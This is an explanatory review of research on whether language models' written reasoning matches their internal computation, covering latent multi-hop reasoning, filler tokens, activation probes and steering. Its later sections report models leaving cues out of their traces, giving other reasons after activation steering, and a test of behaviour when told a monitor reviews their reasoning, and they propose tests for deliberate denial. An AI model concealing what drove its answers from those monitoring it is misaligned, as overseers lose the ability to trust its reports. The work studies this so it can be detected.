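A model can sometimes answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can answer without working out the year. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the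 training text.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The second result is strong evidence of unwritten reasoning, because the models can't have memorized the combination.

Meaningless text can make a model's answers more accurate. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. The researchers recovered the intermediate values with 82–94% accuracy by applying the logit lens at the dots and having another model interpret the resulting lists of tokens.

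They also tested whether the model used what it had stored at the dots. For questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", they replaced the activations there with those from a question about a different fact. The other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. This is direct evidence of reasoning that a reader of the text could not detect, though the problems were simple enough for the researchers to know which intermediate values to look for.

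### Answers that appear in activations first

A model may also settle on an answer early in a long trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning. They trained a classifier on the model's activations, forced the model to answer immediately (a behavioral probe), and asked another model to guess from the text so far.

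On easy questions that mainly require recall, the classifier and forced answering could often identify the answer from the start, well before the text revealed it. On hard science questions, all three methods began with low accuracy and improved together. Goodfire, the company behind the study, reports in its *Reasoning Theater* summary page that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the classifier was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the easier benchmark and kept about 97% of the original accuracy. Much of the text on those questions was unnecessary for reaching the answer, though some of it may have served as a check.

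A classifier that seems to detect a model's decision in its activations may instead be detecting the next name in the text. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle. One classifier predicted the candidate the model was about to name with 96.6% accuracy, while another predicted the model's final answer with 22.1% accuracy, close to the chance level of 18.6%.

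This can't explain every early answer. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, a classifier could identify the final answer more easily than the next option, and could identify the final answer before the trace had named any option. The two experiments used different models, tasks and classifiers, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

A model stopped partway through its trace may give a different answer from its final one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) elicited answers at successive points in the trace and found that they changed substantially, usually becoming reliably correct only near the end.

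Interventions on a model's activations give better evidence of an early decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from activations whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before its first reasoning token. Shifting the activations along the direction encoding this choice reversed the model's behavior in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning trace often contained a justification for the new choice rather than objections to it.

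### Why an omission isn't necessarily a deception

Leaving an influence out of the trace is not by itself deception, because a model can give a misleading account of its behavior without planning to mislead anyone. In the tool-calling experiment, the researchers caused the change themselves, and the model had no obvious motive to hide it, but it still gave other reasons in its trace.

A cue may also influence which reasons appear in a model's reasoning trace. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates, using the same résumé under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. Traces almost never mention such biases, but the names changed how often certain considerations appeared. Each stated reason could have affected the decision as described in the trace, while the name affected which reasons appeared there. Similarly, a prime can change a person's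 choice of sentence structure without their noticing.

Training offers another ordinary explanation for why a trace leaves out a cue. Goodfire notes that reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so a trace only has to be useful to the model. Goodfire calls a trace "performative" when the deliberation in it continues after the answer can be read from the model's activations, and says the term does not imply that the model is being deceptive.

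An intention to deceive would be more plausible if a model left out an influence mainly when disclosing it had negative consequences. When Gema and colleagues told their models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning, the gap between cues in messages and cues in tool outputs changed by at most 7 percentage points, and not in a consistent direction. This gives little sign that the models omitted cues strategically, though both rates could have changed without changing the gap.

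GPT-OSS-120B's omission of hints from its final answers would be a good case for a stricter test. Researchers could keep the trace in the model's context and ask directly whether the professor's opinion affected its choice. If the model answered no after relying on that opinion in its trace, it would have made a false statement with the relevant information in its context. Researchers could then vary whether acknowledging the influence led to a penalty, such as a lower grade. Denials that appeared only when there was a penalty would be much stronger evidence of deception than leaving the hint out of an answer.
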